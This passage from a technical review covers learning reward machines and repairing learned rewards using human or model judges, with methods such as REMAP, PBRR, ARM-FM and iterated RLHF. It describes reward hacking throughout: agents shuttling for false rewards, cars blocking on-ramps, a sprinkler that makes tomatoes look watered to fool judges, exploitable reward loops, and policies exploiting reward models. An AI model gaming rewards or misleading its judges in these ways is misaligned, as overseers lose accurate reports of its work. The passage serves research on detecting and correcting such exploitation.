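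This guarantee can fail when the agent misreads behaviour. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent infers a person's goal from their actions, but in one of two states it always perceives the same action, whatever the person does. The person may prefer that state, or may prefer the other state and have their actions misread, and the observations fit both explanations equally well. If the second explanation is true but the agent considers it less likely, the agent chooses the wrong state and stays there, with the maximum possible regret.

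A change of environment can also expose an error. In the building where the only route to the office crosses the coffee machine's cell, the expert heads for the office whether or not it has coffee, because it will get any coffee it needs on the way. No histories conflict before the delivery, so a one-state reward machine that rewards reaching the office explains the behaviour.

If a new door then opens a shortcut, an agent that retrains on this machine will exploit the error as before, but this time without an observed reward to correct it. The learner would need new demonstrations in the altered building, where the expert would walk past the door before getting coffee and use it afterwards. Those two histories would refute the one-state machine.

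## Putting human or model judgement in place of the reward

If no sensor measures the reward, a person or another model can judge what the agent did. Someone who watches the agent walk in and out of the office without coffee can record a reward of 0. The trace then contradicts the one-state machine, and JIRP can correct the error as usual. But judges are slow and see only a small share of the agent's episodes, so whether they catch an error depends heavily on which episodes they see and what they are asked.

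### Asking whether a sequence completes the task

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for learning an automaton from yes-or-no questions. The method uses Angluin's L* to choose sequences of subgoals, such as "visit the trees, then the barrels". A demonstrator carries out each sequence in the environment and answers according to whether the environment reports success, not by their own judgement. If the sequence is impossible, the answer is no. After a yes, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations of the same sequence.

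The automaton supplies only the agent's memory. The reward comes from a neural network that takes the environment's state, the automaton's state and the action as input. Inverse reinforcement learning fits this network to the demonstrations. After training, the algorithm measures how often the policy completes the task. If the success rate is too low, it simulates episodes until it finds a sequence that the automaton misclassifies, then resumes L* with that sequence.

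In the hardest of three navigation tasks, an aerial vehicle had to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order meant failure. One intermediate automaton accepted the correct sequence but also accepted sequences with an error near the start. The algorithm found a correct automaton within three iterations on every task. On ten new maps, the final policy completed the hardest task in 96% of attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning had a success rate of 11% with one memory bit per type of region and 0.3% without memory.

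This test measures real success, so an agent that pursued false successes would fail it and trigger a correction. But the search stops as soon as a policy passes, so the automaton may still be wrong about routes that this policy doesn't take. The expert's target in Rens and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

### Asking which of two sequences is better

People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, a version of L* that asks a teacher which of two label sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. REMAP treats the reward at the end of each sequence as an unknown, and merges the unknowns of sequences the teacher calls equally good. A constraint solver then picks values for the unknowns from a known list of possible rewards, so that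 they match the teacher's ranking.

An agent can exploit learned rewards even when their ranking is correct. In the building with the manager's office, the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5. Suppose REMAP has only compared sequences that don't involve the manager. Those comparisons show that a delivery beats everything else and that everything else is equal. The solver can then set the rewards for other steps and for a delivery to 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or 1 and 5. With 1 and 5, the agent gets 1 for every step until it makes a delivery, which gives 5 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth 10, so the agent never delivers.

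REMAP therefore also shows the teacher its complete machine. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence it gets wrong and the correct reward. If the teacher can always do this, REMAP is certain to end with the smallest correct machine after at most n + r − 1 checks, where n is the number of states and r the number of possible rewards. REMAP's machines attach rewards to states, so the one-office coffee task needs four states (no coffee, coffee, delivered, episode over) and, with two possible rewards, at most five checks.

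A person can't reliably compare a whole automaton with an idea in their head. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that had access to the true machine and compared the learned one with it directly.

The other version of REMAP replaces the complete check with random tests. For the kth check, the teacher draws at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

label sequences at random and looks for one that the machine gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine errs on at most a fraction ε of sequences from the same distribution. For ε = 1% and d = 5%, the first check takes 369 sequences, and five checks take 2,540.

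Hsiung and colleagues ran this version 100 times on each of 14 tasks in office and crafting gridworlds. As they raised the number of tests per check, the share of runs that ended with a correct machine approached 100%, and the return lost through errors approached zero. The exact version needed about 0.21 · N ln N comparisons to rank N sequences, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences. The simulated teacher's answers were always consistent with one another.

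### What random tests miss

As with Angluin's random tests, the guarantee covers only the sequences that the teacher draws, which may differ from those an agent produces when it exploits the machine. Hsiung and colleagues draw a random length and choose each label uniformly at random. With four possible labels, a particular six-label sequence comes up at most once in 4,096 draws on average. A machine that gives a large false reward for that sequence alone easily meets the 1% standard, and 2,540 tests have at most a 46% chance of exposing the error. An agent that trains on the machine can learn to produce the sequence in nearly every episode.

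More generally, if the agent's policy makes some sequences up to M times as likely as the random tests do, the guarantee limits the machine's error rate on the agent's own behaviour only to Mε. For M = 4,096 and ε = 1%, Mε is far above 100%, so the guarantee does not limit the error rate.

A judge can avoid this problem by testing the agent's own episodes. Suppose the judge scores 299 randomly chosen episodes of the current policy and finds no mismatch with H. If 1% or more of the policy's episodes contained a mismatch, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. By the earlier bound, the judge can be 95% confident that J_H − J_A is less than 1% of G, the largest possible excess of predicted over real return. In the shuttling example G is about 5.3, so the gap is at most about 0.05. This result applies only to the current policy, and the judge has to keep sampling if the agent keeps training,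 because the agent may find another exploit.

Such a sample reveals little about underpredictions. If the agent takes coffee to the manager once in 64,000 episodes, a sample of 299 has a 0.5% chance of including such a delivery.

Random label sequences are better at finding this error. If m stands for the manager's office, c m is one of only nine possible sequences of two labels from c, o and m. A judge who knows the task can say what c m should earn without waiting for the agent to reach the manager's office at the end of a long passage. The same judge could supply negative examples, such as o alone in the building where every route to the office crosses the coffee machine. The two kinds of test complement each other, although random sequences become less useful as they get longer.

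### Comparing episodes during training

The closest experimental evidence comes from learned rewards that are neural networks instead of automata. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network r̂ learned to explain the answers through the formula

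P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Meanwhile the agent trained on r̂ and kept producing new clips. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward r̂. When comparisons were collected only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

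Clips this short would not work for a reward machine. A clip of the agent entering the office doesn't show whether it fetched coffee a minute earlier, so the judge needs the whole episode or at least its labels.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written and that may be wrong. Their method, PBRR, adds a learned correction g to it and repeats four steps:

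1. It trains a policy on the corrected reward.
2. It pairs episodes of this policy with episodes of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human practice.
3. It asks a judge which episode in each pair is better.
4. It refits g to all the answers collected so far.

Suppose the written reward gives points for every office visit, so the agent keeps returning to the office, while the reference policy delivers coffee. The judge prefers the delivery, but the written reward ranks the repeated visits higher. The learner could correct the ranking by raising the reward for the delivery or lowering it for the repeated visits. PBRR penalises changes to the preferred episode's reward, so it tends to lower the reward for the repeated visits. It also penalises changes to the rewards of pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly.

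This bias suits overpredictions, but it can favour the wrong repair when a reward is underpredicted. If the reference policy takes coffee to the manager and the agent takes it to the ordinary office, the manager's reward should be raised, but the penalty favours lowering the ordinary office's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore gradually reduce both penalties over the iterations. If neither policy visits the manager, the judge never sees the missing reward.

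The experiments tested PBRR on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses, automated cars in traffic, and a gridworld in which the agent waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the written reward favored high average speed, so the cars learned to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway. A program that knew the true reward supplied noisy judgements. After two updates, averaged over three runs, PBRR did better than every alternative in three environments and matched the best one in traffic. In all four environments, it ended with a better policy than the reference policy.

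PBRR outperformed one of the alternatives, which compared the trained policy's episodes only with one another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. Comparisons are also less informative than numerical scores when the agent shuttles in every episode. All its episodes are then about equally bad, and ranking them doesn't reveal that shuttling should earn nothing.

PBRR also has a theorem resembling part of JIRP's convergence proof. It assumes that the judge makes no errors and ranks episodes by how far they fall short of optimal behaviour, that the learner collects every possible pair, and that the corrected reward agrees with all the answers. Under these assumptions, once the policy stops changing between iterations, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward, though not necessarily optimal. Roughly, if the reference policy were better,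 a corrected reward that agreed with the stored answers would also rate it higher, so the agent's policy would no longer be optimal for the corrected reward.

A repaired reward can fail again if the agent keeps optimising it after the comparisons stop. Training for longer on the final reward eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task, though not in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

### Retraining the reward on the agent's new behaviour

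Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from comparisons of answers, and the language model then trains on its scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters made the comparisons. Most of the reward models trained on them had 70 million parameters and the policy had 410 million, which is very small by current standards.

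In the first round, a policy that moved far from its starting point got increasingly high scores from its own reward model, while the judge's score fell below zero. By the fourth round, the judge's scores stayed positive even for policies that had moved just as far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth.

Two of JIRP's design choices also worked best here. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, and JIRP likewise keeps every counterexample. Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the most robust choice, and basic JIRP similarly resets its q-functions. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the policy didn't recover from its earlier exploitation, and its average score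 from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

JIRP's proof of convergence does not apply to these networks, because it requires that a reward machine never be inferred again once a counterexample has ruled it out. A neural reward model only has to fit its data well on average, so it can keep an old error or reintroduce one. This may be one reason some exploitation remained after all four rounds.

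PBRR's correction depends only on the latest transition, so its results can't show how well judges help a learner find missing states. The correction can't treat an office visit with coffee differently from one without, whereas an automaton learner can use the same judgement to add a state that separates them.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can also write the automaton from a description of the task, before the agent has run any episodes. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, use such an automaton as advice for a version of JIRP. The automaton accepts the label sequences that might earn a positive reward and rejects the rest. Every machine the learner infers must agree with the stored traces and the advice.

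The learner uses environment reward to correct this advice. If the agent earns a positive reward on a sequence that the automaton rejects, the learner adds the sequence to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, the learner continues without advice.

Advice that accepts too much does little harm, because it rules out fewer machines and the learner still checks its own machine against real rewards. Underprediction results when the advice rejects too much. If the language model leaves out the manager's office, for example, every machine that follows the advice gives no reward for a delivery there, and the learner can find the error only if the agent happens to make one.

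Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that their learner converges to an optimal policy even if the language model gives the worst possible advice. Like JIRP's proof, theirs assumes that the agent keeps exploring and that episodes are long enough. For the coffee task with a three-state advice automaton, their bound is 1,944 steps. In two case studies with a simulated car, they report that advice from GPT-3.5-Turbo sped up convergence by 30%. If the learner never updated wrong advice, it could learn more slowly than with no advice.

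In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole reward machine and the code that detects its events. A second model or a person criticises the draft, and the first model revises it over several rounds. This process includes no systematic test against the agent's episodes. During training, the agent receives the environment's reward plus the machine's, but a mismatch between the two doesn't change the machine.

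Adding the real reward doesn't cancel a false one. With the machine that rewards any office visit, a delivery earns 1 from the machine and 1 from the environment, and ends the episode. Shuttling earns about 5.3 from the machine and nothing from the environment, so the agent still prefers it.

The machines worked well in many tasks. GPT-4o wrote one that let an agent mine diamonds in a Minecraft-like world, where an agent with only the environment's reward made almost no progress. But some drafts needed human help.

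| Task | What a person changed |
|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | Nothing |
| Mine a diamond | Nothing |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | Added a transition for dropping the key |
| Search a corridor of rooms for a key | Asked for rewards for intermediate progress |
| Move objects with a robot arm | Rescaled the rewards, because the robot could settle for grasping an object without moving it to the goal |

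In the robot arm example, a person corrected the exploitation by hand. The person took the place of JIRP's counterexample test, but changed only the sizes of the rewards.

Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that a machine's extra rewards preserve the optimal policy if no loop in the machine has a positive total and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. The robot-arm machine in their appendix violates the condition on loops, although they state that all their machines meet it. The agent receives 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then loses 0.40 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each round therefore adds 0.20. Before discounting, 15 rounds add up to 3.00, more than the 2.90 the agent receives from the machine for approaching, grasping, moving and placing the object. The environment's own success reward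 makes finishing more attractive, and Creus Castanver and colleagues do not report that any robot exploited the loop.

A short program could find such loops without human or model judgement, and the paper suggests formal verification as a future way to correct machines automatically. But a program that only looks for loops would miss other errors. For example, a machine that ends the episode with a reward at any office visit has no loop to exploit, yet it still rewards the agent for arriving without coffee. Detecting that error requires knowing what the task is.

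### Judges who make mistakes

Human judges sometimes pick the wrong answer even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes about 5% of answers to easy questions wrong. Their network can average out such errors.

REMAP cannot allow for wrong answers because it treats every answer as a fact. It would need about 97 comparisons to rank 100 sequences. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 97 are right is less than 1%. Asking several people and taking the majority answer helps considerably.

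| Judges per comparison | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that all 97 results are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 89% |

REMAP may not detect a wrong answer from the teacher. It sorts sequences with as few comparisons as it can, so it rarely requests one whose result it could infer from earlier answers. A mistake can therefore produce a wrong ranking that contains no contradiction. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

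Majority votes don't help when something misleads all the judges in the same way. In the tomato gridworld, the agent can step onto a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. PBRR learned to avoid this trick because its simulated judge knew the true reward. A person who saw only what the agent sees would think all the tomatoes were watered and prefer that episode. With such a judge, JIRP would replace a correct reward machine with one that rewards the trick, as in the boat race.

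The same concern applies to model judges. Wolf and colleagues measured success by the score of their 7-billion-parameter judge, so their experiment can't reveal errors that the judge shares with the smaller reward models. As the smaller models come to agree with the judge, a policy trained on them may start to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A model can also miss errors it has been told to look for. ARM-FM's critic had standard instructions to check for missing edge cases and for rewards that an agent could hack, but a person still had to point out that the agent might drop the key, and to rescale the rewards for the robot arm.

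A judge with access to evidence that the agent's actions don't distort is harder to mislead. In the tomato example, this evidence could come from a moisture probe in the soil, which would read dry even if the garden looked watered from the sprinkler.
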